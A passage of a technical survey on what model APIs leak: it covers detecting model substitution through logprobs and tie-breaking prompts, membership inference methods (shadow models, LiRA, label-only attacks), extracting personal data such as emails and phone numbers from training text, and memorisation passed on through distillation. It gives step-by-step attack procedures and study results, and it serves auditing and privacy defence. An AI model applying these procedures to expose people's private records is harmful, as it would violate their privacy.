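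| Signature | What the API must return | What a forger of the parameters faces | What is unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | More logprobs than the width | Linear algebra on about as many outputs as the width | Nothing; forgery is easy |
| Ellipse | At least as many logprobs as the width | Millions of outputs and a very slow fit | That single outputs are hard to forge |
| Ranking | Hundreds or thousands of tokens in order | An NP-hard problem, in the worst case | The same, and how hard typical cases are |

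All three signatures are fragile. After a single training step that changed no weight in Pythia-70M by more than 0.00012, the new version could not produce any of the complete rankings tested. Yet all three depend only on the final layers, so a host could replace everything before those layers and still pass a signature check. The signatures are better suited to proving where a particular output or leaked file came from than to checking a service from day to day.

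### Monitoring one token

Many customers only want to know whether the model they tested last month is the one answering today. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed that a short list of logprobs is enough for this. The method treats each logprob as a noisy measurement, because identical requests get slightly different values:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token with its top logprobs. Repeat this to get a baseline batch (10 responses in their tests), and collect another batch later.
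2. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob within each batch. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens to get a single number, S.
4. Pool the two batches, split them at random many times, and recalculate S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

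If the average for "mat" moves from −0.17 to −0.20 and the average for "sofa" moves from −2.17 to −2.02, then S is (0.03 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.09. The random splits show whether noise alone could produce a value this large.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

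| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 passages of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The tracking method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect, because one step changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The tracking method's lead over the algebra test is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost between them is not. The prices are for sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting a batch of 10 takes ten hours.

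Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Hourly testing at the usual 5% threshold would raise over 400 false alarms a year per endpoint, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

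No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, while xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the 37 changes may have come from new hardware or software, which the method can't distinguish from a new model. One looked like a change to the tokenizer, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

### How the checks fail

Logprobs can differ between servers even when each runs the model it claims to. Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two kinds of chip and two serving programs and got different logprobs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is large for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A customer comparing two hosts may therefore mistake a difference in hardware or software for a difference in model. Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones avoids some of this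 problem, unless the host has changed its hardware or software.

The reported probabilities may also differ from the ones the model used. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) warns that an API may rescale the displayed probabilities to sum to one, or return probabilities that don't match how often it gives each answer. Rescaling is fairly harmless, because it shifts every logprob by the same amount and so preserves the gaps between them. Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because a dishonest host can recognise likely test prompts, send those to the genuine model and send the rest to a cheaper one. The prompt "x" would be easy to recognise, although an auditor can easily vary it.

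A provider can also make the test impossible by not returning logprobs, or more expensive by requiring longer outputs. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned logprobs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Identification from text alone

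Text is enough to tell very different models apart, but often not enough to detect the substitutions a host has most reason to make. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantised models' text from the originals', but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name failed when a hidden prompt told it to give a different one. Model equality testing could detect some quantised models, but not when the host used the quantised version for only 20% of requests.

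It has worked better at detecting outright fakes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Answers from one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from those of OpenAI's own models.

Newer methods extract more information from text. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Each model gives certain answers much more often than others, and these answers differ between models, so answer frequencies serve as a fingerprint. With 40 types of question, the method wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors and wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models. With eight types, or about 120 queries, both rates were 10.6%. The method identified the right model family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. In 10 of 34 cases where two hosts claimed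 to serve the same model, their answers differed as much as those of different models.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores the responses locally and allows for honest differences between servers. The test raised no excess false alarms on 26 honest endpoints and detected a host that substituted another model for 10% of requests. It used a few hundred requests and cost cents. This overcomes much of the weakness that Cai and colleagues found in equality testing.

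Text does almost as well as logprobs at detecting changes to a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always gives the same answer, but on these prompts it alternates between two. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If the change puts one logit ahead by 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Rounding and variation between servers, which hamper other tests, help this one by creating many exact ties that would otherwise almost never occur.

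To find such prompts, the user sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. With five of them, sampled three times an hour, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. Over 23 days they detected changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, and Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method doesn't work where the provider hides a model's reasoning, because the user can't see the first token.

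A host that recognises the test prompts can defeat this method too. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. The chip certifies which program and weights it is running, and in their test this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. The customer would no longer need the model's probabilities, but the host would have to agree to install the hardware.

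## Testing whether a text or record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record that the tester already has, whereas the tests in the previous section compare whole models. If a hospital trained a model only on records of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training set has learned that the patient has cancer. Authors can use the same test to look for evidence that a language model was trained on their books.

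### Why training leaves traces

Each training step raises the logit of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. In the cat example, 1 − p is 0.158 if the training sentence ends in "mat", which the model gives a probability of 84.2%, and 0.998 if it ends in "carrot". The probability of a sentence outside the training set changes only through what the model learns from other sentences.

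The traces should therefore be clearest where the model was wrong. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and measuring how often the actual next token moved up in the model's ranking. Where the model's first choice was wrong, the token moved up 69% of the time in training texts and 52% of the time in other texts. Where the first choice was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

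Training data also leaves stronger traces in a model that does much better on it than on new data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used Google's prediction service to train classifiers on shopping records. With two classes of shopper, the classifier was right on 98% of new records, and guesses about whether a record was in the training data were no better than chance. With 100 classes, it was right on 66% of new records but nearly all its training records, and 93.5% of the records that the attack flagged were in the training data. Random flagging would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the records tested were in the training data.

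### Shadow models

An outsider can see how confident a model is about a record, but not how confident it would have been without training on it. Shokri's solution was to train "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training data the tester chooses and therefore knows:

1. Train several models of the same kind as the target on similar data, using the same commercial service if the target's design is secret.
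2. Collect each shadow model's probabilities for records it trained on and for records it didn't.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of probabilities apart.
4. Give that classifier the target's probabilities for the record in question.

The attacker can also make up the similar data. Shokri and colleagues started from random shopping records and kept changing them until the target classified them confidently, which took about 156 queries per record. Shadow models trained on these synthetic records still gave the attack 90% precision, though it now found only about half of the members.

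They then restricted what the target returned. These are the percentages of correct guesses about membership, for two datasets with 100 classes each:

| What the model returns | Shopping records | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Top 3 probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Top label and its probability | 89% | 82% |
| All probabilities, rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
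| All probabilities at a temperature of 20 | 84% | 76% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

The non-target probabilities hardly matter for this leak. Hiding all but the top probability lowered the attack's accuracy by three points on one dataset and one point on the other, so returning fewer probabilities protects very little. Changing the training worked better than most of the output restrictions. A penalty on large weights cut the attack's accuracy on shopping records to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%.

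### The likelihood-ratio test

A simpler attack flags every record on which the model's loss is low, but some records are easy for any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this attack on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were in the training data.

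They therefore compared each record with itself. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and asks which group the target resembles more. It first converts the probability p of the correct answer into a score:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

The earlier logistic regression example used the same formula. Probabilities cluster near 1, but these scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the tester only needs the mean and spread of each group. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "with" curve divided by the height of the "without" curve, both measured at the target's score.

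Suppose the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, which is a score of 4.6. The scores of models trained with the record centre on 5, those of models trained without it centre on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target is 0.4 from the first centre and 1.6 from the second, so the ratio is

exp(−0.4² / 2) / exp(−1.6² / 2) = exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3

The score is 3.3 times as likely if the record was in the training set. For an easier record, the two groups might centre on 4.7 and 4.5. The same probability of 0.99 would then give a ratio of almost 1, which is no evidence either way.

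The score depends on the total probability of the wrong answers, not on how that total is divided among them. When the model's answer is correct, the top probability is therefore enough to compute the score, even if the API returns nothing else. Rounding might weaken this test more than it weakened Shokri's attack. At two decimal places, every probability above 0.995 becomes 1.00, so scores above 5.3 can't be told apart.

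For most of their datasets, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models. A small image classifier took six minutes to train, so a full set would take about 26 hours on one machine. If each record is in a random half of the shadow training sets, the same set of models can be used to test every record. A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence on that record is unusually high. At a strict threshold, it found at most 20% fewer members.

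### Why average accuracy misleads

If members are rare, a record with a ratio of 3.3 is still unlikely to be a member. If one candidate record in a hundred is a member, the ratio raises the odds from 1:99 to 3.3:99, a probability of about 3%. The tester needs a much higher ratio to accuse a company of using a record or to conclude that a patient has a disease.

Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). The ranking of attacks changes a good deal when judged this way. On two sets of small photographs they got these results, in percent:

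| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Shokri's shadow models | 59.6 | 0.3 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Long's attack on outliers | 53.5 | 2.2 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

Long's attack produces confident predictions only for unusual records, so its average accuracy is poor, but it finds training records that the low-loss attack never identifies confidently.

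Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members of the training set. An attack with 63.8% accuracy on both members and non-members would flag 638 members and almost 36,000 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the candidates it flags would be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA would flag 84 members and 99 non-members. At 0.001%, it would flag 22 members (2.2%) and about one non-member.

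LiRA works less well against models trained as a careful company would train them. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that standard methods against overfitting weakened the attack, as did starting from a model pretrained on other data. They also set the attack's threshold using shadow models, since a real attacker can't see the target's scores on known members, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. Precision often fell from near perfect to much lower levels.

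When Jebreel and Sánchez retrained the models, the records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed, although the overall ranking of records by risk was steadier. They cite an earlier comparison of six attacks in which fewer than 40% of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. A model's owner can therefore use one run to show that the model leaks, but not to reliably identify whose records to remove.

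### Attacks that see only labels

Someone who sees only labels can guess that every misclassified record was a non-member. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data:

accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

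Shokri's model of shopping records classified 66% of new records correctly. If it classified nearly all its training records correctly, the gap attack would score about 67%, and the 66% in the label-only row above would be no better than this baseline.

A tester can do better by measuring how far a record must change before the label flips. In logistic regression, this distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so it contains the same information as the probability. The earlier example had weights of 2 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. At the input (1, 0), the score is 1 and the weight vector's length is 2.06, so the label flips at a distance of 0.49. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected roughly the same relationship in neural networks. They estimated the distance either by moving along the boundary between labels or by adding random noise and counting how often the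 label stayed the same.

They tested the noise method against MemGuard, a defence that alters the returned probabilities without changing the label. These are percentages of correct guesses, with half the records being members:

| Records | Gap attack | Using probabilities | Using probabilities, with MemGuard | Using labels, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
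| Purchases | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the usual attack, which uses confidence scores, to random guessing, but had no effect on the attack that uses only predicted labels. Its original evaluation included only attacks tuned on undefended models. The gap baseline guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. A defence that pushes an attack's accuracy below this baseline has stopped only that attack, because an attacker can still use the baseline.

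The noise method used 10,000 queries per record in these tests, which would cost $1 if a thousand queries cost ten cents, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume. On CIFAR-10, walking along the boundary matched the best attack using probabilities after about 2,500 queries, or 25 cents. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four points. Limiting the queries per account would not help much, because an attacker can open more accounts.

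Training on shifted copies of each image improved the target model's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%, but also made one label-only attack stronger. The model had learned to recognise the shifted copies, so the attacker could test those too. Only strong penalties on large weights and differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, consistently reduced the leak.

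These are average accuracies on small, heavily overfitted models. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks also succeed at very low false-positive rates. Hiding probabilities may therefore make an attacker less certain whether a particular record was in the training data, even where it barely changes the attack's average accuracy.

### Scores for language models

To test whether a language model was trained on a text, the tester runs the text through the model and reads the logprob of each actual token given the tokens before it. Most methods use only these logprobs. The simplest method averages them. Others divide their sum by the compressed size of the text, to adjust for repetitive writing, or subtract a second model's logprobs, to adjust for text that any model would find easy to predict. Min-K% averages the logprobs of only the least likely tokens, because an unfamiliar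 text is more likely to contain some very improbable ones.

Min-K%++ compares each actual token's logprob with the model's whole distribution at that position. It subtracts the average logprob of tokens sampled from that distribution, then divides by their standard deviation. In the cat example, the average is −0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.88. If the text continues with "sofa", which has a logprob of −2.17, the score is −1.9. At another position, the actual token might have the same probability, 11.4%, but be the most likely token, with the remaining probability spread evenly over 100 others. Its score would then be +2.8, so the score distinguishes two cases that the token's probability alone would not.

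Min-K%++ is the clearest use of non-target probabilities in membership inference, but it has not helped against fine-tuned models. Ilić and colleagues compared it with the plain average in nine combinations of model and dataset, and *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) reports six more comparisons on medical notes. Min-K%++ did worse than the plain average in 14 of the 15.

Comparing the target with the model it was fine-tuned from works much better. The method of Ilić and colleagues uses only positions where the target's first choice is wrong. It divides the sum of the increases in the actual token's logprob since fine-tuning began by the sum of the decreases. If the logprob rose by 0.6 and 0.3 at two such positions and fell by 0.1 at a third, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Jawad and colleagues instead take the tokens to which the target gives the lowest probability and measure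 the share whose probability is higher than in the original model.

| Fine-tuned model and data | Method | Members found at 1% false positives | Best earlier method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | Ilić | 66.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, news | Ilić | 46.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, synthetic clinical notes | Jawad | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, augmented clinical notes | Jawad | 42.5% | 38.8% |

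On film reviews, Jawad's method lost to a plain comparison of the two models over the whole text.

How the owner fine-tunes the model matters more than its size. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2 7B on news articles from another collection, their attack found 99% of members at a 1% false positive rate. When they used LoRA instead, it found 17.6%. For GPT-2, it found 82.6% with full fine-tuning and 1.5% with LoRA. LoRA is therefore a useful protection, although they tested only one LoRA setting.

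Seeing only the top 20 logprobs hinders these methods more than it did with Shokri's classifiers. The tester needs the logprobs of particular tokens, and the most informative are those of unlikely tokens, which often fall outside the top 20. Jawad and colleagues therefore describe their method as suited to models with open weights rather than to ordinary APIs. Both methods also need the original model or a closely related one, which is easy to find when a company has fine-tuned an open model.

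### Pretraining data and blind baselines

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning and usually shows each passage to the model only a few times, so each passage leaves a weaker trace. Much of the early success in detecting pretraining data came from how researchers had chosen the texts. In WikiMIA, a common benchmark, the members come from Wikipedia articles about older events and the non-members from articles about events after the models' training, so a reader can separate many of them by looking for dates.

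Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested this with blind baselines, classifiers that read the text but never query the model. On eight benchmarks, these beat the best published attacks. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, repeated the comparison on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, which draws members and non-members from the official training and test portions of the Pile, a public collection of text. The figures are AUCs:

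| Method | WikiMIA, Pythia-6.9B | MIMIR, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob | 0.645 | 0.572 |
| Adjusted for compressed size | 0.690 | 0.611 |
| Min-K% | 0.671 | 0.586 |
| Compared with a smaller model | 0.675 | 0.497 |
| Blind classifier, words only | 0.970 | 0.646 |

The blind classifier learns from texts already labeled as members or non-members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Its success shows a flaw in the benchmark, because if the words alone separate the two groups, a high score for an attack doesn't show that the model leaked anything. Even MIMIR has some of this flaw, perhaps because it excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, which makes the remaining ones slightly unusual.

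A weak test might also miss a strong leak, so Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA-style attacks on language models at scale in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Maricato, they found that an attack can score respectably overall even when its decisions about individual texts change with the randomness of training. Jebreel and Sánchez found the same instability in much smaller models.

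### Attacks from text alone

A tester without logprobs can give the model the beginning of a text and see how closely its continuations match the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) usually supplies the first half, samples 50 continuations, and measures how much of the second half reappears in them in runs of several words. On TÜLU-65B, a fine-tuned model, this detected fine-tuning data with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.92 using logprobs.

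On Wikipedia articles split by date, the method scored 0.83 for GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder test from two versions of the same articles, one from before 2017 and one edited after the models' training. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.55, and GPT-4's fell from 0.84 to 0.57. The higher scores may mostly reflect the models' inability to continue articles about events missing from their training data. On the harder test, sampling did at least as well as the methods that read logprobs, with 0.64 against 0.58 for LLaMA-65B, but neither score is high enough to conclude that a particular article was in the training data.

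Maricato reached a similar conclusion on MIMIR, where adding sampled text to the blind classifier raised its AUC by only 0.009, which could be chance. He argues that the average is the wrong thing to measure, because a few documents may leak badly while most don't leak at all. He proposes testing extraction document by document:

1. Take a training document that contains an email address or telephone number, and give the model the text just before it.
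2. Sample 32 continuations and check whether any contains the exact address or number.
3. Repeat with the beginning of an unrelated document. If the same address or number appears again, don't count it, since the model may produce it anywhere.

By this standard, Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for telephone numbers. The rate was about three times as high in code and similar files as in ordinary prose. The smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, leaked 5.6%. Removing near-duplicates from the training data made no detectable difference.

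This is a more tangible harm than a high AUC, and an attacker can cause it without any probabilities. However, a model given a person's name and employer may guess an address it has never seen, because many companies build addresses in the same way. The control in step 3, which uses an unrelated beginning, would not catch such guesses, so detecting them would require running the same test on documents that the model never trained on.

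Membership inference and extraction can also give different results in principle, as *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high the probability is. If training raises the probability of an address from one in a billion to one in a million, the change is strong evidence of membership, but a user would need about a million samples to see the address. A famous passage may be easy to extract even though removing one copy from the training data wouldn't change its probability, so a membership test for that copy could miss it.

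### A sound test

The owner of a model can run a better test than any outsider, because the owner can decide at random which records to leave out. An author who suspects that a company used a novel usually has no comparable novel that the company left out by chance. For an owner, the evidence above suggests the following:

1. Before training, assign each candidate record to the training set or a held-out set by a coin flip. For a finished model, use an official random split, never a split by date.
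2. Train a blind classifier on the two groups. If it beats chance on records it hasn't seen, fix the split before testing the model.
3. Train the target as you would for release, with the same protection against overfitting and the same fine-tuning method. If you will also release a student distilled from it, test the student too, since soft labels can pass on memorised records.
4. For a classifier, train shadow models that each include a random half of the records, and use the likelihood-ratio test. For a fine-tuned language model, compare it with the original at the tokens it gets wrong.
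5. Set the threshold on the shadow models and report the share of members found at 0.1% false positives. Use at least 10,000 non-members, because with 1,000 that rate allows only one mistake. Then calculate the precision if 10%, 1% or 0.1% of candidates are members.
6. Repeat the test with each kind of output the API might return. For labels, include the gap attack and a noise or boundary attack with at least 2,500 queries per record.
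7. Retrain the target with several random seeds, and treat a record as exposed only if most runs flag it.
8. For a language model, also try to extract names, addresses and other sensitive strings from individual documents, with held-out documents as a control. Report the rate for each kind of document, because an average over code and prose hides the difference between them.

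## Checking whether soft labels pass on memorised data

A hospital that can't release a model trained on patient records might use that model, the teacher, to label public text, then train a student model on the labels and release only the student. Some researchers have proposed this process, called distillation, as a privacy measure because the student is never trained on the records. It protects patients only if the teacher's labels contain nothing that the teacher memorised about them.

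### Random labels

A student that correctly classifies a photograph of a dog from its teacher's training set may just have learned what dogs look like. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová ruled out this explanation by drawing every label at random. With no pattern to learn, a student can only guess the label of a record it never saw, unless the teacher passes on information about that record.

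The teacher first memorises the whole set of records. The student then trains on the teacher's soft labels for some of the records, and the researchers test it on the rest. In a small example with three classes, students that trained on 60% of the records got about 50% of the others right. Students trained on hard labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. With 20 classes, the figures were 66% for soft labels and 6% for hard labels.

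### When the student can solve for the teacher

Logistic regression shows how this happens. Suppose a teacher with two weights and no constant has memorised three records whose labels came from coin tosses:

| Record | Random label | Teacher's logit | Soft label for "yes" | Student trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 2 | 0.881 | yes |
| (0, 1) | no | −0.5 | 0.378 | yes |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1.5 | 0.818 | no |

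Each soft label gives one linear equation in the weights, as in the copying attacks described earlier. Solving the first two equations gives weights of 2 and −0.5, so the student correctly outputs "yes" for the third record. Hard labels for the same two records would also have allowed weights of 1 and −2, which give "no" for the third. Training fitted the teacher's weights to all three records, so its exact scores on two of them reveal its answer for the third.

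With d features, the student needs d independent soft labels to identify the teacher. If it is trained on a share ρ of the n records the teacher memorised, it has enough once ρn reaches d. The teacher can memorise random labels for only about 2d records, so the student recovers all the memorised labels when n is between d/ρ and 2d. For 1,600 features and a student trained on 80% of the records, that range is 2,000 to 3,200 records. In the experiments, the limits were about 2,020 and 3,140. A student trained on less than half of the records can't recover all the remaining labels this way, though it may still do better than guessing.

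Hard labels for the teacher's own records only repeat the labels originally assigned by coin toss, so they contain no information about the other records. But hard labels for new inputs depend on the teacher's weights, so the label-only search described earlier could still recover the other records' labels, with more queries.

### Temperature and the smallest entries

At temperatures near zero, soft labels become hard labels and no longer pass on memorised data, while higher temperatures generally strengthen the effect. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this with small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it had learned the rule.

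At a temperature of 10, the soft labels passed on memorised data, since students that saw enough of the teacher's memorised sums got all the others right. The students did as badly as the teacher on sums it had never seen. At a temperature of 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and they could learn the rule with enough data.

In networks with one hidden layer and 100 classes, zeroing even the smallest entry of each soft label hurt students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher, and zeroing 10 or 50 entries hurt them more. Students could recover records of a class missing from their training data, much like Hinton's student that never saw a 3, but they failed when the researchers deleted that class's entry from the soft labels of the other classes.

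Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that top-k lists may therefore fail to pass on memorised data, but a careful copier could probably still recover it by treating the missing entries as unknown instead of setting them to zero. In a linear model with 100 classes, a full soft label gives 99 equations and a top-20 list gives 19. By that count, the copier needs at least five times as many labels, provided that different classes appear in the lists.

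### The GPT-2 experiment

The test closest to a real language model used GPT-2 with a classifier on top. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on its soft labels at a temperature of 20.

| Share of records the student saw | Accuracy on the rest | Unseen records it got right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% | about 1,020 of 4,800 |
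| 50% | 52.4% | about 1,570 of 3,000 |
| 80% | 65.2% | about 780 of 1,200 |

Guessing would have got 0.1% of the records right, or about five in the first row. Unlike some of the simpler models, no student recovered everything.

These conditions favoured the leak. The students had the same architecture as the teacher, also started from pretrained weights, and received all 1,000 probabilities for records that the teacher had memorised. But they could name a sequence's class only when given the sequence. Someone who already has a patient's details might learn the diagnosis this way, but wouldn't discover patients they didn't know about.

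### Real photographs

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used membership inference to test natural data. They trained teachers on one set of CIFAR-10 photographs and students on another, with near-duplicates removed, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack on the students. The attack was less accurate on average against the students than against the teachers, but for 5% of the photographs its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points, so distillation did little to protect them.

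From the teacher's scores for ten other images, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot was in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had raised the teacher's "bird" scores for them, although "bird" was a non-target class for those images. In general, the evidence of whether a private record was in the training set was mostly in the logit for that record's class on a few of the student's images.

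A student learns about the teacher's records only through the labels, so the labels contain at least as much information about those records as the student does. Even so, the attack on the students worked better than the attack on the labels, presumably because training combines weak evidence from many labels. Anyone who releases soft labels should assume that others will train students on them.

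At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 reduced the share of members the attack found about fourfold. This helps only if the labels stay private, because anyone who has them can reverse the temperature scaling, except for information lost to rounding.

### Language-model students

Studies of verbatim recall are more reassuring. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion on the same passages. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33% of passages and the student for 0.07%. An ordinary model of the student's size, trained without distillation, did so for 0.17%. The teacher had memorised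 1,955 passages that the ordinary models had not, and students memorised only 18 of these.

Their explanation is that hard labels force a small model to give high probability to text it can't predict well, while soft labels let it stay uncertain. Students trained on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities also recalled 0.07% of passages, but they picked up 50 of the passages the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for students trained on probabilities. An API that returns only text may therefore pass on slightly more verbatim memory. The study doesn't test whether students can recall passages they never saw, since their data came from the teacher's training set.

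Model size also affects how much distillation reduces memorisation. *From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025), a small study of GPT-2 models, found that a model with 120 million parameters reproduced 33% of its training answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% after distillation on soft labels. At 760 million parameters, the figures were 52% and 47%, so distillation made much less difference.

Translation models gave the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained student models on their teachers' translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than models of the same size trained on those originals. They were also 57% more likely to complete a translation after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence, which is a stronger sign of memorisation.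 The students still memorised less than their teachers.

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) kept the teacher's and student's training sets separate, with 5,500 question-and-answer records in each. All six distillation methods they tested leaked membership in the teacher's set. At low false-positive rates, students that trained on the teacher's text tended to leak the most. The researchers also report that for 11.35% of samples, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher. This figure is harder to interpret because verbatim recall was highest on tasks such as classification and answering questions about a supplied passage, where a model can often guess the answer. Membership inference worked worst on those same tasks.

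Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) found in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* that attacks were about as accurate overall against students as against teachers, but correctly identified actual members more often when the target was a student.

### Why students can memorise less and still leak

A student can reproduce much more memorised data than it should, even when it reproduces far less than its teacher. The GPT-2 student that correctly predicted 21% of the unseen classes failed to reproduce most of what its teacher had memorised, but it still did about 200 times better than chance.

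The tests also differ in how much the student must get right. Naming a class takes one correct choice, while reciting a passage takes 50 correct tokens in a row. A student with a 95% chance of getting each token right would complete all 50 only 8% of the time, so a test of exact recall can miss a large partial leak. This difference may also explain why Borkar and colleagues found less recall at higher temperatures, while Jagielski and colleagues found more membership leakage. A higher temperature flattens the labels, which lowers the student's confidence in the exact next word but gives more weight to the small probabilities.

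Finally, the GPT-2 students had as much capacity as their teacher and were trained on at most 4,800 records for 200 epochs. The students in Borkar and colleagues' study were about a ninth of their teacher's size and were trained on a million passages for four epochs, so they had much less capacity to store what their teacher had memorised. None of these differences explains why distillation increased memorisation in translation models, and that result is still a reason to test each system separately.

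### A planted-record test

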